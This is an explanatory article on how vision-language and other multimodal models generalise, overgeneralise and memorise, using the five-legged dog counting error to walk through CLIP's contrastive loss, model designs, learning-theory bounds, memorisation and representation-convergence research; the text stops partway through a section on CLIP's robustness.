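# How large multimodal models generalise, overgeneralise and memorise

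## What these models are, and what it means to generalise, overgeneralise and memorise

A large multimodal model is a large neural network that handles two or more kinds of data, called modalities. Common modalities are images, text, audio, video and depth maps (images that record distance instead of colour). Most of the models in daily use are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. For example, a user can upload a photograph or a diagram and ask a question about it. Developers train these models on very large collections of images and text, much of it from the web. The user's photograph is normally not in the collection, so the model's usefulness depends on how it handles images it wasn't trained on.

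When shown a picture of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has, a large multimodal model usually answers "four". Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image generator to make side-view pictures of well-known animals and then add one leg to each. They discarded the pictures in which the extra leg was unclear and gave the rest, including 68 five-legged mammals, to five leading models of 2025, with neutral prompts such as "Count the legs of this animal". The models counted the mammals' legs correctly 2.50% of the time. The same models made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures.

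Newer models do better without doing well. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, gave 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 among them, 554 pairs of images. One image of each pair is ordinary, and its twin is a counterfactual image: an image with one familiar feature made unusual, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. (The pictures, the alterations and the question format all differ from those of the dog test, so the distance between 2.50% and 49.5% is no measure of a year's progress.)

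The model's wrong answer about the five-legged dog has at least three possible explanations. The part of the model that processes the image may have lost the fifth leg, so later parts couldn't count it. The leg may have come through, but the model may have applied the regularity that dogs have four legs to a dog that was an exception. Or a particular training item, such as a photograph of a very similar dog with a question and its answer, may have left a trace strong enough to produce the word "four". Each of these would happen in a different place, so it helps to know how the models are built.

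### Embeddings and contrastive learning

Neural networks compute on numbers, so a model must first convert every input into numbers. The encoder is the part that does this. It returns a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long, called the input's embedding. An image encoder may return one embedding for the whole image, one for each small patch, or both.

A model has to be trained to produce lists of numbers, called embeddings, that describe images and text well. Much of this field uses contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of mismatched items apart. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected the pairs from the internet using 500,000 search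 terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because the text that accompanies pictures varies so much. Training the model to predict only which caption belongs to which image was far more efficient.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both put their results into the same space. Training takes a batch of N matching pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, N × N numbers in all. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. N of these similarities belong to true pairs and should be high, and the other N² − N should be low. For image number i, with s standing for similarity, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

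$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

This is the InfoNCE loss. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. CLIP also computes the loss for picking the right image for each caption, and averages the two losses. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

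Suppose a model compares one image with two captions. The right caption has similarity 0.8 to the image, the wrong one has 0.3, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 8 and 3, whose exponentials are about 2,981 and 20.1. The probability of the right caption is therefore 2,981 / 3,001, or about 0.993, and the loss is about 0.007, which leaves training almost nothing to improve. With a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give a probability of only 0.62 and a loss of 0.47, so training would keep widening the gap between them. Radford and colleagues let the model learn the temperature along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07.

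In practice, CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, and the wrong captions for each image were simply those of the other images in the batch. To pick "a dog on a lawn" out of thousands of captions about cars, weddings and recipes, the encoders need to detect the dog and the lawn, but hardly ever the number of legs. Suppose a batch did contain both "a dog with five legs" and "a dog with four legs", with similarities of 0.80 and 0.78 to the picture (these numbers are invented). The probability of the right caption would then be about 0.55 and the loss about 0.60, so training would push strongly to separate the two captions. But captions this similar seldom appear in the same batch, which is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that contrastive encoders capture details like leg counts poorly.

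A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training. It embeds the image and a sentence for each candidate label, then selects the label whose sentence embedding is closest to the image embedding. This is zero-shot use, which means doing a task without any worked examples. (Few-shot use puts a few worked examples in the prompt, also without further training.) On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

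### Four designs

CLIP's idea, and often its encoder, went into the models that came next. Of the four best-known early large multimodal models, ImageBind (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to CLIP. It maps six modalities into one shared embedding space, where matching items from different modalities get nearby embeddings. The modalities are images (with video as pairs of frames), text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. No large dataset contains all six together, so Girdhar and colleagues used images to link them. They took the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and froze them, so that training left their internal numbers unchanged. Then they used the InfoNCE loss to train new encoders for the other four modalities, each on data that naturally comes with images, such as sound with video or depth with photographs. Two of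 these datasets were small, and training repeated them 50 times.

This training never paired audio with text, yet their embeddings ended up close enough for zero-shot classification. Two embeddings that are both similar to a third are not guaranteed to be similar to each other. If a text and a sound each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the same image, each lies about 37 degrees from it, and they may lie as much as 74 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.28. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well audio and text align.

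ImageBind produces embeddings and similarities, not text. To write about an image, a model has to pass it to a language model. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, does this while keeping both the language model and the vision encoder frozen. The vision encoder is trained beforehand with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. Between the two is a connector, the trained part that passes a vision encoder's output to a language model. Flamingo's connector first condenses any number of image features into 64 vectors. New layers inserted between the language model's layers then perform cross-attention on these vectors. At each position in the text, a new layer computes a weighted mixture of the 64 vectors, with weights that depend on the text so far. A gate multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the combined model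 initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and the image gradually begins to affect its output during training.

Flamingo learned from the text and pictures of about 43 million web pages, from some 2.1 billion image-text pairs and from 27 million short videos with descriptions. Its largest version has 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers of a network, of which 70 billion belong to the frozen language model. What it learned to do was to predict the next piece of text:

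$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\le \ell})$$

Here y is the text, cut into small pieces, and x stands for the images that precede each piece. The objective rewards the model for predicting the next word correctly, whether it used the picture or the text before the word. For example, the model can predict "four" after "the dog stood on all" without using the picture.

LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is simpler. It joins CLIP's frozen image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, with a single matrix W. The language model receives H = W·Z, where Z is the image features. H is a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a word embedding, and the model processes them as if they were words. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this connector as a small multilayer network, but the original paper uses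 one linear layer. Training first updated only W, on 595,000 captioned images, and then updated W and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions about images with suitable responses.

A text-only version of GPT-4 generated those 158,000 examples. Liu and colleagues gave it captions that people had written for each image, plus a list of the objects in the image with their coordinates, and prompted it to write conversations, descriptions and reasoning as though it could see the image. The topics included counting objects. For anything the captions and list left out, GPT-4 could rely only on its prior, which is what a model expects before it takes the particular image into account. For example, the caption "a dog runs across a field", with one box labelled "dog", contains no information about the dog's legs. Liu and colleagues restricted the conversations to questions with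 definite answers, which should have kept out the worst guesses, but a model trained on these examples could still easily pick up some of GPT-4's expectations.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, that accepts text and images in any order and produces text. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, data or training in the report, citing competition and safety, so it is not publicly known how GPT-4 takes in images.

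| Model | Takes in | How an image reaches the output | What training changed when joining the parts | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Images and video, text, audio, depth, thermal images, motion readings | As one embedding in a space common to all six | The encoders for audio, depth, thermal images and motion | Embeddings |
| Flamingo | Text mixed with images and video | Through 64 vectors and added cross-attention layers | The connector only | Text |
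| LLaVA | Images and text | Through a matrix, as extra "words" in the input | The matrix, then the matrix and the language model | Text |
| GPT-4 | Images and text | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Text |

Of these four models, only ImageBind is known to have a shared embedding space in the strict sense, though people often speak as if all of them had one. LLaVA places image features among word embeddings, but its training doesn't require the vectors for a picture of a dog to lie near the vector for the word "dog". They only have to lead the model to produce the right text. Flamingo's training doesn't require this closeness either. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4 has a shared space.

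Results about shared spaces, such as theorems on contrastive learning or measurements of which embeddings lie near which, therefore apply directly to CLIP and ImageBind. In Flamingo and LLaVA they apply only to the vision encoders, which contrastive learning produced, and a written answer depends on much more than the encoder. The possible sources of the error "four" also differ. ImageBind could make it only by placing the picture nearer to "a dog with four legs" than to "a dog with five legs". In LLaVA the error could also come from the language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about dogs before it received any images.

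### The models in use in late 2026

All four models are now dated. GPT-4o, which also handled sound, succeeded GPT-4 in 2024, and the GPT-5 series came later. The model families with downloadable weights that Alzahrani and colleagues tested in 2026 include Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemma 4. These now do what Flamingo and LLaVA did. None of the newer models is a counterpart to ImageBind, which compares items across modalities and does not generate text.

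The old designs still help in reasoning about the new models, within limits. Vo and colleagues distinguish two ways of building a vision-language model. One trains a language model on text alone and attaches a vision encoder afterwards, as Flamingo and LLaVA do. The other trains on text and images together from an early stage, which may make it impossible to attribute an error cleanly to "the vision part" or "the language part". Outsiders often cannot tell which approach the developer of a closed model used. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's documentation of its models since GPT-4o is scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from testing them.

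### Generalisation, overgeneralisation and memorisation

Generalisation is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) distinguish three senses of the word: the process of drawing a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of the rule to new cases. A test of a finished model measures the application. It tells us little about the process, and only as much about the rule as the chosen cases reveal.

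How well a model generalises depends a lot on how much the new cases differ from its training data. The easiest cases come from the same distribution as the training data, such as another snapshot of an ordinary dog from the same sort of web page, and mathematical results bound the expected error on them. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For a model trained on snapshots of ordinary dogs, examples include a woodcut of a dog, a thermal image of one, and a dog with five legs. Ilievski and colleagues point out that under distribution shift, no guarantee exists in the general case.

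Measuring a shift requires comparing the new data with the training data, which nobody outside the company has for closed models. The test items may not even be new. A model's training data can contain test questions, images or answers, which is called contamination. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems it used to test GPT-4 had been in the training data, so it scored each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

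Overgeneralisation is applying a learned regularity to a case where it does not hold. Ilievski and colleagues describe it as a confident false prediction that ignores a critical difference between the new case and familiar ones. They include some of what people call hallucination, as well as predicting a person's traits from the statistics of a group. The opposite fault is undergeneralisation, in which a change that should not matter, such as a different camera angle, alters the output. When a picture is changed so that the right answer changes too, a model that overgeneralises keeps its old answer. Counterfactual images are changed in this way, so they are good at exposing overgeneralisation but of little use for finding undergeneralisation.

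One cannot tell from a right answer which regularity a model has learned. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells oranges from avocados by colour alone, which works on every ordinary orange and avocado. A vision-language model might likewise have learned to count legs, or to recognise the species and report the number that goes with it. Both procedures give the same answer for ordinary dogs. Alzahrani and colleagues make this point about their unaltered images, where a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the picture for counting at all.

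Memorisation has a loose and a strict meaning. Ilievski and colleagues use the word loosely, for learning details from the training data, including both facts and noise. They observe that this is sometimes desirable, as with the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and sometimes harmful, as when a model has stored the name of a president who has since left office. Vo and colleagues use the same loose sense when they attribute the answer "four" to memorised knowledge about animals. In the strict sense, a model has memorised a training item if it would behave differently on that item had it been trained without it. Removing one sentence about Paris would make no difference, since thousands of others state the same fact. Similarly, "dogs have four legs" is a prior learned from countless texts and pictures, no single one of which is responsible for it. A model can therefore learn such facts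 without memorising them in the strict sense.

The strict sense of memorisation is the one that matters for privacy and copyright, where the worry is about somebody's photograph, and for contamination, where it is about a particular test question. It also distinguishes memorisation from overgeneralisation, while the loose sense tends to merge the two.

### What the dog can and cannot settle

A single answer can involve all three. This could happen if the altered picture was made from a real photograph that appeared in the training data with a question about the dog's legs and the answer "four". The model generalises by treating the animal in the altered picture, which it has never seen, as a dog. It overgeneralises by giving the usual number of legs to a dog that has a different number. If the model were trained again without the photograph, the probability of "four" might fall, to use made-up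 figures, from 0.97 to 0.90. That difference of 0.07 is memorisation, even though the model would answer "four" both times.

The remaining possibility, that information about the fifth leg never reached the language model, can be only partly tested. Vo and colleagues used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that receives only the embeddings from a vision encoder, and it distinguished the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. This suggests that such encoders keep the detail. But a probe needs access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the five tested models do not give, so the result must come from other encoders and applies to the five only by analogy. Information present in an embedding may also get lost in the connector or have no effect on the language model.

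The clustering of the errors doesn't settle the matter either. Of the wrong leg counts in the dog test (including those for three-legged birds), 94% were the usual number for the animal. Alzahrani and colleagues found the usual number in 77% of the errors on their altered images, and argue that poor counting would have scattered the errors over different numbers. That seems right for careless counting in general, but a model that simply missed an added leg would also count four, the usual number. Pictures with a part removed are better evidence, because overlooking a leg on a three-legged dog cannot produce "four", so something other than the visible legs must have led to that answer. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number more often after removals (64–67% of the time) than after additions (22–36%).

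Weak visual evidence and a strong prior can also combine to produce an error. Suppose a model combined them using Bayes' rule. If its prior favoured four legs over five by 10,000 to 1, and the evidence in the picture favoured five by 100 to 1, the model would still wrongly favour four by 100 to 1. Fixing either the weak evidence or the strong prior would correct the answer, so which one to blame is partly a matter of taste. As far as anyone knows, real models don't do this calculation explicitly, but the example shows how the same error can be both a failure to see and a rule applied too widely.

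It is harder still to tell whether a stored item contributed to a model's response. Tests with altered pictures cannot show this, however many pictures they use, because it depends on what was in the training data and what a model trained without that item would have done. For the five closed models in the dog test, only the companies that built them could find out.

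## What theory predicts about learning from several modalities

Learning theory starts with assumptions about how data arise and derives what any model trained in a given way should get right. Its results can therefore cover models that outsiders cannot inspect, but the assumptions hold only partly for real images and text.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than it did on its training data. The simplest one concerns a learner that picks one rule from a list of H candidates after seeing n labelled examples. If the training examples and the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule on the list satisfies

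$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.029. So, with at least 95% probability, a rule that gets 2% of the training pictures wrong will get at most about 4.9% of new ones wrong. The reasoning is the same as for an opinion poll, where a large random sample resembles the population. The bound includes ln H because the learner chose its rule after looking at the sample.

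This version is useless for large networks. A billion 16-bit parameters allow 2 to the power of 16 billion different networks, and even with 400 million labelled examples the last term is about 3.7, even though no error rate can exceed 1. Theorists get smaller numbers by replacing ln H with finer measures of flexibility, such as the Gaussian average, which measures how closely the rules in a class can match random noise on the training inputs. If the class contains a matching rule for any noise, finding one that matches the labels is not evidence of learning.

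Ilievski and colleagues list three mathematical theories of generalisation, all of which mainly cover test data that resemble the training data. Each theory needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose a model learns to answer a yes-or-no question from a training set that contains photographs but no woodcuts. Two possible worlds could have the same right answers for photographs but opposite right answers for woodcuts. The training data are identical, so training gives the same model in both worlds. Its error rates on woodcuts in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more. More photographs wouldn't change this, so a guarantee for woodcuts needs an extra assumption about how they relate to photographs.

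### When a second modality helps

Models trained on several modalities sometimes outperform specialised models even on tasks that involve only one modality. This can seem odd, because their training is spread over more kinds of data. Lu (2023), in *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, proved that this advantage is possible and identified two conditions for it.

Lu's learner has many unlabelled pairs (x, y), such as photographs of animals with captions, and fewer triples (x, y, z), where z is the label to predict, such as whether the animal lays eggs. From the pairs it learns a connection g, which predicts y from x. From the triples it learns a predictor f that uses both modalities. At test time only x is available, so the learner uses g to predict y and outputs f(x, g(x)). In this example, it is hard to learn from photographs alone which animals lay eggs, but easy once the captions give the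 species.

In Lu's toy example, y = θx for an unknown θ between 0 and 1, and z = sin(1/y). Suppose θ is 0.5 and a learner that knows these formulas sees x = 0.2, y = 0.1 and z = −0.544. It can find θ from this one example by dividing y by x. Without y, it has to solve sin(5/θ) = −0.544. The true value 0.5 is a solution, but so are 0.307, 0.222 and infinitely many others. More examples may not help much, because for some sets of inputs, some value of θ will fit almost any pattern of labels, even a random one.

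For n examples, the Gaussian average is on the order of √n for the straight lines θx and on the order of n for the curves sin(1/θx). Dividing by n gives the error term in the bound, which shrinks like 1/√n with both modalities but does not shrink with one. The ratio between the two error terms, √n, is the largest advantage that Lu's analysis yields, a factor of 100 for 10,000 examples. This ratio compares upper limits on error, so it does not imply that a multimodal model will make 100 times fewer mistakes.

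The general theorem covers T tasks, with n labelled examples and m unlabelled pairs for each. Without constants and a term for unlucky samples, it reads

$$\text{excess error} \lesssim \frac{c_f}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{c_g}{\sqrt{mT}} + L\,R$$

The excess is relative to the best predictor that receives both modalities. c_f and c_g measure the flexibility of the predictors and the connections respectively, and L limits how steeply a predictor's output can change with its input. R is the average distance between the true y and the y predicted by the best available connection. More data shrink the first two terms but not LR, and Lu shows that a better proof could not remove this term in general. For example, if x and y are independent coin tosses and the label depends only on y, a predictor that receives only x can do no better than guess.

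This is why the theorem requires a learnable connection. It also requires what Lu calls heterogeneity, meaning that the label is harder to learn from one modality than from both. If y were a copy of x, the connection would be perfect, but y would add no information. When both conditions hold, two modalities can have a large advantage over one. Lu constructs a family of problems on which the two-modality learner makes no errors. For every class of single-modality rules, the family includes a problem on which a learner using that class fails by a constant amount, however many examples it gets.

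That result shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that learning from photographs and captions is one of them. Lu calls the examples somewhat artificial, and the limit L is restrictive for deep networks (it excludes sin(1/y), which oscillates faster and faster near zero). The conditions are still a useful check. For example, captions almost never mention how many legs a dog has, so a connection from photographs to captions would not include the leg count. On Lu's account, training on captions should therefore do little to improve a model's ability to count legs.

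### Why contrastive training permits zero-shot classification

Lu's learner needs labelled examples of its task, but CLIP classifies images without any. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*. They assume that each image and its caption share one concept from a list, and that once the concept is fixed, the rest of the image carries no information about the rest of the caption. In a photograph of a stop sign against a blue sky, captioned "stop sign", the sign is the concept and the sky is incidental. They also assume that there are encoders that nearly always score matching concepts above mismatched ones by a margin γ, and whose scores vary little within a concept.

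The contrastive loss is low only if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Under the independence assumption, an image's own caption is interchangeable with any other text about the same concept, including a label such as "a photo of a stop sign". Over many batches, the other captions cover all the other concepts. So a model with a low loss must usually place an image closer to the right label than to the wrong ones, which is the comparison used in zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues had informally compared each training step to a new classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

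Chen and colleagues turn the argument into a bound. If the concepts are perfectly separable, the share of images that get the wrong label is at most ε′/ln 2, where

$$\varepsilon' = (C_B + 2)\left[\varepsilon + 2B\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}\right]$$

Here B is the batch size, τ the temperature, and ε the amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds that of the ideal encoders. C_B, which multiplies everything in the brackets, is roughly 1/(B·p), where p is the frequency of the rarest concept. With a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.1 and CLIP's batch size, the last term in the brackets is about 3, so the bound guarantees nothing. Doubling the margin to 0.2 shrinks that term to about 0.0001. The bound also loosens as the rarest concept becomes rarer. C_B is about 30 if that concept occurs once in a million pairs and about 30,000 if it occurs once in a billion.

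The theory explains why CLIP recognises dogs, but gives no reason to expect it to count their legs. In the five-legged dog example, if the concept is "dog", the number of legs is an incidental detail, like the blue sky, and the theorem doesn't require an encoder to keep it. If "dog with five legs" is a separate concept, it is extremely rare and very close to "dog with four legs". At a margin of 0.02, the term that was 3 becomes almost 9,000.

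Chen and colleagues extend the guarantee to some distribution shifts, provided that the χ² distance between the training and test data stays bounded. This distance is about a million if the test consists entirely of a kind of image that makes up one millionth of the training data, and infinite if that kind never occurs in training.

They also examined training that doesn't push mismatched pairs apart. Minimising only the squared distance between matching items leaves incidental features of the captions in the image embeddings, and they prove that this can cause errors that no amount of data removes. In their experiment, the contrastive loss gave 39.20% average zero-shot accuracy over six datasets, while minimising the distance alone gave 3.47%, about what guessing would give. The proof accounts for only part of this gap. With ten classes, it guarantees an error rate of at least 3.3%, but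 the trained model was wrong 90% of the time on a ten-class dataset.

Later theories keep the general approach. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) also rests on conditional independence, and it separates the effects of the pre-training data, the test data and the wording of the prompts. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) shows that minimising the contrastive loss essentially means finding approximately sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep nearly all the information relevant to a task. For CLIP, the task is matching captions to images.

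### Why rare cases may require memorisation

Rare concepts weaken Chen's guarantee. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that the best way to handle them is often to memorise in the strict sense, so that a right answer depends on one particular training example.

Feldman models the world as a mixture of many groups, such as red buses seen from behind or a particular breed of goat. A few groups are common and many are rare. If 2,000 groups each supply exactly one of 10,000 labelled training pictures, and each group makes up about 1/10,000 of the world, together they account for 20% of test cases. A learner that fits these single examples can get those cases right, as long as each example is typical of its group. A learner that does not fit them has no other information about those groups and has to guess. If there are many possible labels, its guesses are almost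 always wrong, and it loses up to 20 percentage points of accuracy. With only two labels, it would guess half of the cases correctly and lose 10 points.

The benefit of fitting a group's only example depends on how common the group is likely to be, given that it appeared once. If the 2,000 single pictures were flukes from groups that each make up one ten-millionth of the world, fitting them would raise accuracy by 0.02 points rather than 20. But the learner cannot distinguish a useful rare example from a fluke, because each has appeared once. When the data have a long tail of rare groups, it is better to fit both, though the model then also memorises some mislabelled and accidental items. On this account, training methods that limit the influence of any single item, as privacy protections do, should reduce accuracy, most of all on rare groups.

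Linking a few features of a picture to a label is enough for the argument, which doesn't imply that a model must store anybody's photograph in recoverable form. The argument also assumes that a group's own examples are the main source of information about it. Lu's result suggests that this assumption may be weaker with a second modality. An animal that appears in one photograph may appear in a thousand texts, and a model that connects images and text well could use them.

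### Do the modalities converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that neural networks are converging towards one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, with different objectives or in different modalities. The modality would then matter less and less. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and texts would be the shadows, and a large enough model of either would recover the structure of the reality behind them.

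Their mathematical argument uses contrastive learners that pull together observations that occur near each other in time. Under idealised conditions the similarity of two embeddings tends towards

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

which compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of scenes and together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm 3.9. If every scene had exactly one picture and exactly one description, with nothing lost in either, an image model and a text model would arrive at the same 3.9. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this one-to-one condition fails in practice, since no photograph expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech".

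Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16 (1.6 matches out of ten), compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

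The modality gap seems to contradict the hypothesis even for models trained to align images and text. Weixin Liang and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of their shared space. Two untrained encoders already produce separate narrow cones of embeddings, and contrastive training tends to preserve the separation. The loss formula helps explain this because it doesn't directly penalise a constant offset in similarity. Subtracting 0.5 from every image-text similarity multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. For example, with a temperature of 0.1, if the right caption has a similarity of 0.8 and a single wrong caption has 0.3, the right caption gets a probability of 0.993. It gets the same probability if the similarities are 0.3 and −0.2.

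Huh and colleagues compare the distances among images with the distances among texts, and shifting all the texts by the same amount changes neither. The two sets of representations can therefore have the same shape, as they hypothesise, despite the modality gap that separates images from texts. The gap only refutes the idea that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" end up at the same point.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision and language models arrange the same items similarly, and found much less agreement than the original study suggested. With only 1,024 candidates, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. As the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.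 The harder test doesn't fully explain this drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on it. When the number of neighbours was instead set to 1% of the collection, agreement between modalities stayed stable as the collection grew. Images and text seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Captions of up to 500 words reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

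Similarity scores also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using another common measure, centred kernel alignment, and found more similarity among untrained models (0.864) than among trained ones (0.612). Some of the apparent convergence on reality may therefore come from a shared architecture.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) defends a more precise version of the hypothesis. It studies encoders that learn to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing while keeping the embeddings spread out. It proves that separately trained encoders agree up to a rotation if their matching pairs link the same states of the world, such as two photographs or two captions of one scene, and if the best solution is unique up to rotation. Two crops of one photograph don't fully meet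 the first condition, because they also share lighting and viewpoint, which captions don't determine. If an image encoder uses 10 of its 100 dimensions for such details, its squared distance to any text encoder, after the best rotation, is at least 10% of the squared distance between unrelated embeddings. If the conditions fail only slightly, the broad, well-separated directions should still align, but the finer ones need not, which fits what Koepke and colleagues measured. Balestriero and LeCun's text encoder scored 0.184 on the original test, higher than a language model 660 times its size, but that test has only 1,024 pairs and so measures coarse agreement.

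Murphy and Brostow (2026) also provide causal evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They took the internal direction that leads from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, and rotated it into a vision-language model using a rotation fitted on other words. Adding this direction while the model processed a photograph of a dog changed its answer to "elephant". This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a similarity score, though dogs and elephants are again broad categories. However, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that differences in the data rule out a linear match between vision and language, so scale alone will not produce one. The evidence so far favours a weak version of the hypothesis, in which models of images and text represent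 the same broad categories.

### What an experiment could refute

Experiments can test whether a proved theorem explains the behaviour of real models, though they can't refute the theorem itself. If Lu's conditions explain why captions improve an image model, shuffling the captions among the images should remove the benefit, because it destroys the connection between images and captions without changing the amount of data. If the model gained just as much from shuffled captions, the improvement would need another explanation.

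Chen's bound is an upper limit on error, so good results on rare concepts don't contradict it, but they could count against the explanation behind it. That explanation attributes zero-shot recognition to captions that cover the concept, so accuracy should fall as a concept becomes rarer in the training pairs, and fall furthest when the concept is withheld from them. If models recognised withheld concepts as well as included ones, something other than coverage would have to explain their accuracy.

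Feldman's argument predicts that removing a single training picture from a rare group will lower accuracy on new pictures from that group, while removing one from a common group will change almost nothing. If models memorised rare pictures but removing them did not lower accuracy on the rest of the group, the memorisation would be a by-product of training with no benefit.

The strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that fine-grained agreement will rise as both models grow and captions become richer. Koepke and colleagues found evidence against this, but they mostly varied the language models and captions while using a few fixed vision models, and left scaling both kinds of model together to future work. Huh and colleagues also expect hallucination to decrease with scale if future training data are diverse and lose little information, a condition that makes the prediction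 hard to refute. The prediction does not clearly apply to the five-legged dog, because an accurate statistical model of reality would reflect that dogs almost always have four legs.

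## Comparing the training data with what the models get right

If zero-shot recognition depends on captions that cover a concept, as Chen and colleagues' theory implies, models should recognise common concepts better than rare ones. Researchers can test this by auditing the training data. They count how often each concept in a test appears in the training set and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. For example, they might count the training pairs that show a beagle and those that show a wormsnake, then check whether the model recognises beagles more often. This only works if the training set is public, so most audits use open collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images from a web crawl.

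### The dispute over CLIP's robustness

Interest in the training data grew out of a claim about CLIP. Classifiers trained on ImageNet usually lose accuracy on images that differ from ImageNet's in style, viewpoint or background. In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven collections of such images and found that the gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on these images was up to 75% smaller than the gap for ImageNet classifiers.

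A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on shifted images too. To separate the two effects, researchers fit a curve β to many ImageNet-trained models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ImageNet accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that curve:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on shifted images} - \beta(\text{accuracy on ImageNet})$$

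ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's test set. Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points on it, while CLIP models lose about 6. If an ImageNet-trained model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, they will get about 63% and 69% on ImageNetV2, so the CLIP model has an effective robustness of 6 points.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its content, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out size, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the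 original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. A model trained on the pictures with this text, as CLIP is, was no more robust than one trained on the same pictures with ordinary class labels.

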